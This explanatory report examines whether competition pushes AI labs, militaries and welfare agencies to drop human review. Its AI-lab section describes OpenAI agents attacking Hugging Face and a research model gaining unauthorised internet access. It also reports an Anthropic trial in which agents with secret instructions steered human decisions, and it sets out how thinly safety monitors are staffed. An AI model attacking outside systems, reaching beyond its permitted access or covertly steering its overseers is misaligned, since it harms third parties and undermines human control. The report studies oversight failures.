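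They divide this "handoff" into three parts. Agents first take over the work itself, such as writing code and preparing training data, and then the job of reviewing other agents' work. Finally, they take over decisions, such as which experiments to run, whether to start an expensive training run and whether to release a model.

Nearly all the figures come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, criticises the evidence on automated AI research for depending on "patchy, voluntary releases". Each company also picks its own measures, which makes the companies hard to compare.

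### Who does the work

By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company accepted into its shared codebase. This figure does not show who decided what the code should do or whether anyone read it before it was accepted.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has a more informative measure, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The top levels are:

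| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI collaborates, or higher | AI does large parts under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together | Over 90% |
| AI leads | AI does most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result | 26% |
| Full autonomy | AI works with no person involved | None |

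The share led by AI had been under 1% in February. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then analyzed how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was.

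The jump to 26% may also make the change look larger than it was. Most of the work was already at the "collaborates" level or above, so a modest improvement in the agents could move many tasks into "leads" at once.

The definition of AI-led work includes people approving the result. The 26% therefore measures how much labour AI has replaced and how many small decisions it makes along the way, and is little evidence of whether anyone has dropped the final check. Pistillo and colleagues go too far in concluding from this figure that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. Later in the same report, they write that people still control the consequential go/no-go decisions.

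In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's November follow-up put the figure at 5.7. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, including the time of any agents that the first agent starts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. At 5.7, agents run for about 46 hours in total for every eight hours a person works. The measure includes all running time, whether or not the agent succeeds.

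The agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI found in its September report that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing about three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

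### Who checks it

Anthropic uses an automated system to screen every action by agents on its main internal platform before they carry it out. In August the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. A second automated system checks the transcripts of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

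People therefore read one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Safety staff thus read roughly one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. At OpenAI, the comparable share for coding agents was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

These figures cover only dedicated safety review, not engineers reading an agent's code before accepting it. Engineers still seem to do plenty of that, since The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

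Fifty transcripts might be enough if they are the right ones, but nobody outside the companies can tell, because neither has published a test of how often its human reviewers catch real problems. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of that step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airport security already runs a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

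Reviewers also have to act in time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them at 50 transcripts a week would take almost two years, although a company would presumably assign more people.

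### Who decides

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of what the company's agents produce.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude could take on some of these choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another project, nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. People chose the problem, and Anthropic wrote that setting the direction was their only meaningful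 contribution.

A person may also approve a decision that an agent has in effect already made. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86% of the choices. Still, a senior manager who approves a training run based on an agent's summary could be in much the same position as the loan clerk who sees only a score. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones.

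Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect the handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028. One of their sources is OpenAI's September report, which sets a March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. But OpenAI describes that researcher as working under human supervision, so reaching the target wouldn't by itself complete the handoff.

### Rivalry or better tools?

Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. If people always answered at once, a session would finish five times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up less, because a researcher can deal with one session while others wait, and some of the waiting may happen overnight. The figure is good evidence that people are now the slow step, but not that rivalry is the reason to remove them, since a company with no competitors would find the same 80% and would also want to reduce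 it.

Convenience explains much of why AI developers hand research work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives speed as the reason for delegating AI development to AI. METR, an independent evaluator that worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, according to Globaia, an educational site. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell as coding agents got better at providing this help, and one team stopped holding the sessions, a choice that didn't require pressure from a rival.

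Companies outside the race to build advanced AI are doing the same. The Daily AI Digest, a newsletter, reports that Adobe and the payroll firm Gusto let Claude Code run by default with an automated check instead of human approvals. According to the newsletter, Anthropic says teams that do this ship about 25% more code.

The evidence for rivalry is mostly about why developers don't slow down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) counts 1,134 signatories at publication, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI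 development. Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for a common rule like this, but insiders also have an obvious reason to blame their rivals for a risk that they themselves are helping to create.

Anthropic has also argued that the world should have the option to pause, provided that several leading developers stop together and can verify it. According to The State of AI, the company declined to commit to stopping alone, reasoning that this would change who leads but achieve little else. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that once AI models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". A developer that believes this could see even a short delay as a serious risk. The remark comes from an essay on global AI leadership, however, so it may concern competition between countries as much as between companies.

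OpenAI and Anthropic have both had clauses in their safety frameworks that let them relax their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. The clauses show that the companies foresaw competitive pressure and wanted the option to give in to it. If a company used such a clause and named the rival, that would be much better evidence that competition weakens safeguards than the clause itself.

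Alongside its own measurements, Anthropic says it expects the figures to shift if developers agree to pace themselves. It doesn't say by how much or in which direction, but it accepts that its current practice depends partly on what its competitors do.

Better tools are enough to explain why developers began delegating their research, but they don't explain as well why OpenAI is still pursuing fully automated research while writing that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way". OpenAI may be responding to competition, or it may want automated researchers because it expects them to help with safety and make AI cheaper. The public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

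### Ethics teams under pressure

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) studies the people whose job is to raise ethical objections at AI companies. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for signs of "ethics suppression", its term for ethical oversight that has become nominal. Frimpong coded company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work for five things: what ethics structures existed, what authority they had, how strong the competition was, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what the outcome was.

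Frimpong concludes that the visible ethics structures at all four companies had less influence than their prominence suggested. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI. At Meta, oversight often reacted to products after release instead of shaping them beforehand.

The study can't show that competition caused any of this. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies, so the study has no comparison company that faced little competition. One person did all the coding, using only public documents. Google's disputes with Gebru and Mitchell also peaked in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current race. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still took the case as a sign that mature governance is at risk, so it is hard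 to see what a company could have done to count against the theory.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work on some of its models twice in a few months, which suggests that rivalry still leaves developers some choice. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training on its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

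OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can give up a couple of weeks without a promise from anyone else. This is a small exception to the strongest form of the displacement argument. An incident prompted each pause, and OpenAI resumed once it had tighter controls, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether it could sustain a slower pace for a year.

Not every restriction reduced the total amount of research. On August 7, OpenAI found early signs that its model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed machines to run other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI remarks that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Limiting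 one model may therefore do little to slow a company down.

Developers have also let outsiders assess them. Anthropic has given METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. This takes time and can embarrass the company, so it is also evidence against a simple race to the bottom. But the access has limits. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's study of Anthropic the most extensive independent assessment so far, yet most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was also dropped midway. Anthropic itself put the share at about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July, or 12% for research that AI carried out. It considers these figures conservative because it counts work as capability research when it helps safety and capability equally.

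### Which of these limits bind anyone?

| Measure | What it would do | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Ask the US government to back international tools for slowing AI development | No |
| Amodei's November proposals | Require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and delay the use of much stronger models in research | Only if Congress passes them |
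| White House accord, September 2026 | Commit developers to internal safety teams and outside auditors | No, the commitments are voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outsiders inspect and report on a company's practices | Only on terms the company accepts |
| California and New York laws | Require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports | Yes, but mainly on disclosure |

Amodei's plan comes closest to regulating the handoff itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A common delay would give people time to examine the model without giving the lead to a rival that was also covered. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

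Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to set up safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. A company that misses the deadline may suffer some embarrassment, and auditors could make it harder for a company to neglect a check unnoticed. But Gan expects the accord to leave the pace of development unchanged, and that pace makes human review look slow.

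Pistillo and colleagues find that existing laws also mostly do not require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have passed to AI. The researchers want developers to list the decisions that only a person may authorise, and to report every case in which an agent made one anyway. Without such a list, a developer could let an agent approve the next training run and the public might never know.

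## Does military rivalry remove human judgment from the use of force?

The pressure to hand decisions to machines should be strongest in war, because an army that hesitates may lose soldiers or ground, whereas an AI company that pauses training for two weeks may lose part of its lead. Supporters of autonomous weapons mainly argue that people can be too slow to respond to an attack, that an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, that nobody can steer thousands of drones at once, and that the other side may delegate decisions first.

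### Speed, jamming and numbers

Suppose a missile flying at 800 metres a second comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship. The crew has 30 seconds to identify it and shoot it down. For decades, navies have had guns that can fire at such missiles automatically, because a crew that took time to discuss each missile could lose the ship. The crew still decides when to switch the gun on, and few other things near a warship fly like an incoming missile.

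*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that AI handles information faster than any human team, but warns that autonomous targeting could spread from air defence to ground operations and cities. Speed is a much weaker reason to remove human judgment there. If officers plan a strike on a building a day ahead, a ten-minute check barely slows them down.

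Jamming is a more general problem. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, describes the continuous link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's drones. Electronic warfare, hills or distance can break the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. If a pilot with a working link hits the target with probability a, and jamming breaks the link with probability j, a drone that guides itself and hits with probability b does better whenever

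b > (1 − j) × a

Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 60% of the time when its link works, and a self-guiding drone hits 30% of the time. The piloted drone is the better choice until jamming breaks more than half of the links. If jamming breaks 80% of them, the piloted drone hits 12% of the time, and the army needs about eight piloted drones for each hit, compared with about three self-guiding ones. An army might then prefer the self-guiding drone, although this comparison ignores whom each drone hits by mistake.

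Piloted drones also require many people. According to CSIS, a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine involves three to six: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. A thousand drones attacking at once would need a thousand pilots. Software can do the flying whether or not people choose the targets. One commander could still pick the area, the hour and the kind of target for the whole swarm, much as a lender's managers set limits for a model that approves each loan.

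The fear that an enemy will delegate first can create pressure to delegate even if the enemy hasn't. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that the United States can't match Russia's rate of learning by deliberating. But its account of Russia is inconsistent. It first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with its V2U, and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. An American planner who read only the later passage would feel much more pressure to catch up.

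### What people still decide in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test, because both armies have strong reason to drop any human check that makes them lose battles. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

Jamming often cuts the link between an attack drone and its pilot close to the target, just when the pilot needs it most. In response, engineers have made many of these drones guide themselves over the last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. Software then follows that vehicle through the drone's camera and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. The pilot chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the link is gone.

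CSIS reports that drones in Ukraine routinely use navigation assistance and automatic target recognition, in which software picks out likely targets in the video. It gives no hit rates for drones with and without these functions, which would be needed to test the jamming argument. Figures from manufacturers or the armies would also need to be read with caution, since both want the drones to look effective.

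Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits their range and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact. In this case, the contest between jammers and drone makers made the pilot's link to the weapon more reliable.

People can still exercise judgment over a weapon that has no link to an operator. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. Most drones of this type fly unsupervised to coordinates that people enter before launch, as many missiles do.

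After more than four years of full-scale war, a commander still decides whether to attack in a typical drone strike. This counts against the strongest form of the argument that military rivalry displaces human judgment. It is less clear whether the armies are limiting automation on purpose, since the software may not be good enough yet. CSIS treats the three to six people involved in a strike as a burden that only software can relieve.

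### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points out that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up a weapon that selects its own target with software that suggests targets to an officer.

| System | Who picks the target? | Can a person stop the attack? | How control can fail |
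|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The pilot or commander | Yes, while the link works | Jamming |
| Drone that guides itself at the end | The pilot or commander | Often not in the last stretch | The software follows the wrong object |
| Autonomous weapon | Software, after a person activates it | Only if it has a working link | It attacks something nobody intended |
| Targeting software | Software suggests, an officer approves | Yes, before the strike | The officer approves without really checking |

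The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. CSIS wants the definition to also cover software that directs other weapons, since an army could keep a pilot on every drone while a program determined where they all went. Both sides in the war in Ukraine already use such software to combine video, satellite images and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, a permanent programme.

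An officer can approve every target that software proposes and still have little control. At a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough, because AI is taking a greater role in identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each. If the software produces 1,000, the officer has 29 seconds for each, close to the 20 seconds reported in some wartime accounts from 2024.

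The testimony warns of a risk but does not measure it. The witness list for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's 2026 congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes staff from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which want tighter limits. Planted false targets, like the planted faults proposed for checking AI agents' work, would give a better measure.

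Three members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, proposed a more direct remedy in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that their bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. That would force someone to look at separate evidence and would slow strikes down. The bill's general rule for intentionally lethal uses is looser. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the "or" might let the military choose the easiest of the three.

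### From "appropriate judgment" to "any lawful use"

American policy has never required a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists said at the time that the directive aimed to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The directive lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, while supporters of autonomy cite broken communications links as a reason to let drones act alone.

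The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so a person might meet the requirement by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version didn't radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

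The Pentagon has described its directive on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it said the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive defines and regulates weapons that need no further human action once activated. The statement makes sense only if "in the loop" includes switching the weapon on, which is an even looser use of the phrase than Allianz's for its insurance claims.

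Since January 2026, U.S. military policy has moved towards wider use of AI. NOTUS reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that month encouraging an "AI-first" fighting force. On January 9, Hegseth also ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Xiaodon Liang, 2026). Suppliers therefore can't impose their own limits, and only the law and the Pentagon's own rules would require a human check.

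Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. It labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

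The dispute is a rare documented case of an organisation being punished for insisting on a limit to what is delegated to AI. But the penalty came from a customer rather than a competitor, and that customer was a government, which also makes the rules. Rivalry may still have mattered indirectly, because the Pentagon wanted to move quickly and another supplier might have accepted its terms. One supplier's refusal, like one lender's decision to keep its human reviewers, protects human control only if others do the same.

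On June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that bars suppliers from withdrawing a model from military use on their own, even over a safety concern. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum gives Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, and requires a review every year after that.

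The memorandum keeps some human oversight. CSIS notes that it makes people accountable at every level of command and requires that the military be able to monitor and correct AI systems. However, correcting a system after a strike can't undo the harm to the people it hit.

The Pentagon is also reorganising itself around drones. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, or top-level fighting headquarters (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorise such a command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

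The command's approved mission stresses cheap unmanned weapons, rapid production and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. This is firm evidence that the Pentagon wants many more drones, but weaker evidence that it wants fewer human decisions, because an unmanned weapon can still have a remote pilot. However, if the military buys drones faster than it can train pilots, it will have a practical reason to let software fly them.

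### The Senate's attempt to write human judgment into law

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would, for the first time, put detailed rules on autonomous weapons into law. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A weapon would need to allow human supervision, include a stop mechanism and a fail-safe for manual control, and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

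In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It evidently sees no conflict between wide use and human control, and there may be none for a weapon with a reliable link. Human control is harder to maintain over a jammed drone. The bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), on which the committee largely based its draft, would require a means for people to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, but nobody can send that command to a drone that has lost contact. The military could make the drone abort when the link fails, which would give up the advantage of autonomy, or it could argue that a person exercised control before launch.

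Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft keeps the directive's vague phrase, although the list of required features makes it more specific. Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

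Another provision requires the Pentagon to study how AI affects essential fighting skills. This could matter because officers may lose the skill of finding targets if they stop using it, as the colonoscopy doctors may have lost theirs.

The Senate draft had not become law by late 2026. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to it as a bill, S. 4784. The House of Representatives had passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The House Armed Services Committee's version told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. If the House approach prevails, the Pentagon, which wants to use the weapons, will also define how much human judgment is appropriate.

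### Why an army might keep people in charge

Armies have selfish reasons for keeping humans in control that many firms lack. One is friendly fire, which commanders have a strong reason to prevent because it harms their own side or its allies. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. Human control did not prevent these deaths, because the crew trusted a wrong classification.

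Commanders want weapons that do what they expect. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that nobody can reliably predict how AI will behave in conditions unlike its training. In most industries such conditions arise by accident, but an enemy will create them deliberately. A decoy that fools one drone may fool every drone with the same software, whereas a thousand pilots are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Militaries can therefore gain an advantage over their rivals from human judgment as well as from speed.

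Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict that neither side wants. Suppose two countries' autonomous patrol boats meet in disputed water. One boat fires because its software misclassifies a turn as an attack, the other returns fire, and nearby drones join in before either government knows about it. No outside authority can halt a battle the way a stock exchange can halt trading when programs react to each other like this. The two governments would therefore need limits in place beforehand, such as a rule that boats never fire first without a human order.

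Law also adds some pressure to keep a person involved. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, who thinks Congress is responding to concern that the United States could be exposed legally and ethically if an autonomous system killed civilians and no person had clearly made the decision. Fear of blame might lead an army to keep real human control, but it might equally lead the army to add a nominal overseer to take the blame.

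These pressures protect civilians least. A commander whose drones hit their own side will hear about it quickly and want the problem fixed, but may never find out if the drones hit a family in enemy territory.

### Would China and Russia accept a common rule?

A rule that bound every army would remove the fear of being the only one to hold back. At a UN meeting in 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It has since defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, they must be impossible to stop once started and able to learn and expand their abilities on their own. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would require China to give up little and would leave most autonomous weapons legal. Russia has argued that existing law is enough, and in 2024 it voted against a General Assembly resolution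 on autonomous weapons that 166 countries supported.

For the UN's exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules and safeguards. This goes further than a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, because it would also cover software that only advises an officer. The United States, Russia and Ukraine would have to give up tools they are already using or building, so they are unlikely to agree while the war in Ukraine continues.

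Even if rival states agreed to require human approval, checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Rules on visible behavior, such as where autonomous boats may patrol, would be easier to verify.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the hard case for the argument that military rivalry displaces human judgment. The stakes are extreme and a leader may have only minutes to respond to a reported attack, yet rivals have endorsed human control. The United States, Britain and France committed to it in 2022. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

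Part of the explanation is that a country that acts on a false alarm could bring about its own destruction. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. When a single error could destroy a country, a human check is worth keeping even if it catches only a small share of errors.

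Letting AI decide is also less useful for nuclear launches than for a drone whose radio link is jammed. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it doesn't need to launch within seconds. A country that feared losing all its weapons and its leaders in a first strike would be under more pressure to automate. Protecting weapons and communications from attack may therefore do as much to preserve human control as promising to keep it.

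The Biden–Xi agreement has no inspections and does not include Russia. Presidents can also drop a predecessor's commitments. Trump's June memorandum, for example, rescinded Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, although Biden's memorandum is separate from the agreement with Xi. The Senate draft would make part of the American commitment harder to reverse by banning the use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

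The ban would not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that. Under the ban, a president could keep sole authority to launch while relying on AI to report an attack, assess it and list responses. A president with six minutes to decide and a single AI assessment could be in nearly the same position as the officers in Critch's war story, who had no way to check the alarm.

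## Why do public agencies without market rivals drop human review?

A welfare office that keeps human review doesn't risk bankruptcy or military defeat, and its claimants can't take their claims elsewhere. This makes public agencies a useful test of the competitive-displacement argument. If they drop human review too, budgets, backlogs and targets may be enough to explain why, and a firm that drops review isn't necessarily responding to its competitors. That wouldn't rule out competition having an effect where rivals do exist.

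### What agencies compete for

Public agencies and their chiefs compete for money, tasks and credit. Each department wants a larger share of the budget, and a chief who brings the minister a large saving may get to run the next new programme.

Ministers judge agencies mostly on results they can see before the next budget. An agency can count the cases it closed and the money it recovered within months, but a wrong decision may come to light only years later, when somebody wins an appeal. By then, the official who took credit for the savings may have a different job. Suppose an office drops a human check and doubles the number of claims it handles, but now gets one in twenty wrong. It can report the extra claims that year, but the errors will surface only if the claimants appeal, and many won't.

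### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the scheme's software spread the year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no earnings while on benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000.

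Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would probably have caught this. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints the overview of the official inquiry's report, which describes the older process. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person in each case and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt removed these steps and left the person to disprove the debt online. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters. In trials, only about 40% of people made contact, and the software could raise a debt against anyone who didn't.

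Internal emails published in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) show why officials wanted the change. The Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, compared its records with tax data and found 260,000 people with possible discrepancies for a single year. It had staff to review about 30,000 a year, so checking them all would have taken almost nine years. One official wrote of "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". The backlog created by automated matching became the reason to automate the next step.

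The expected saving was also large. A January 2015 briefing forecast that 866,857 reviews would save A$1.2 billion, more than enough to cover the cost of every other proposal in the document. The government had made reducing debt a priority, and a new minister had just asked for ways to protect the welfare budget.

The emails also show some bureaucratic competition. When a colleague sent figures to the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, a senior Human Services official complained that "now we have given away control of it!" The official also suggested keeping the savings available to offset Human Services' own spending. But no other department was offering to collect the debts more cheaply, and Social Services was much less keen on the idea. Its policy staff advised in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law.

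A second department, Social Services, could have protected human review. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that a Human Services official intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The proposal that reached ministers didn't mention averaging.

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging couldn't prove it. The government later refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also agreed to pay about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and up to A$548.5 million more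 in a settlement the court approved in June 2026. The court noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

The robodebt scheme was meant to raise over a billion dollars, but it has cost up to A$660 million in settlements, on top of refunds and running costs. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, says payments for individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began.

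### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency was under a different kind of financial pressure. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis, and that the state cut its spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011. An auditor found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency then commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. Carr gives no figure for the expected saving.

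From October 2013, Michigan's MiDAS system decided fraud cases by itself. The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked its conclusions and that it had imposed large penalties automatically, according to Bridge Michigan. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a data-import fault that led MiDAS to often accuse people based on incomplete information. A clerk who reviewed the file might have noticed that information was missing.

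The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review found 93% of the computer's fraud decisions up to early August 2015 were wrong. That rate applies only to decisions made without human review. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000, with more cases still to check. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

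Michigan changed the system in 2015, after nearly two years. It took until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people who had sued, in addition to earlier refunds. The settlement was less than half of what MiDAS cost, which news reports put at $47 million or $52 million.

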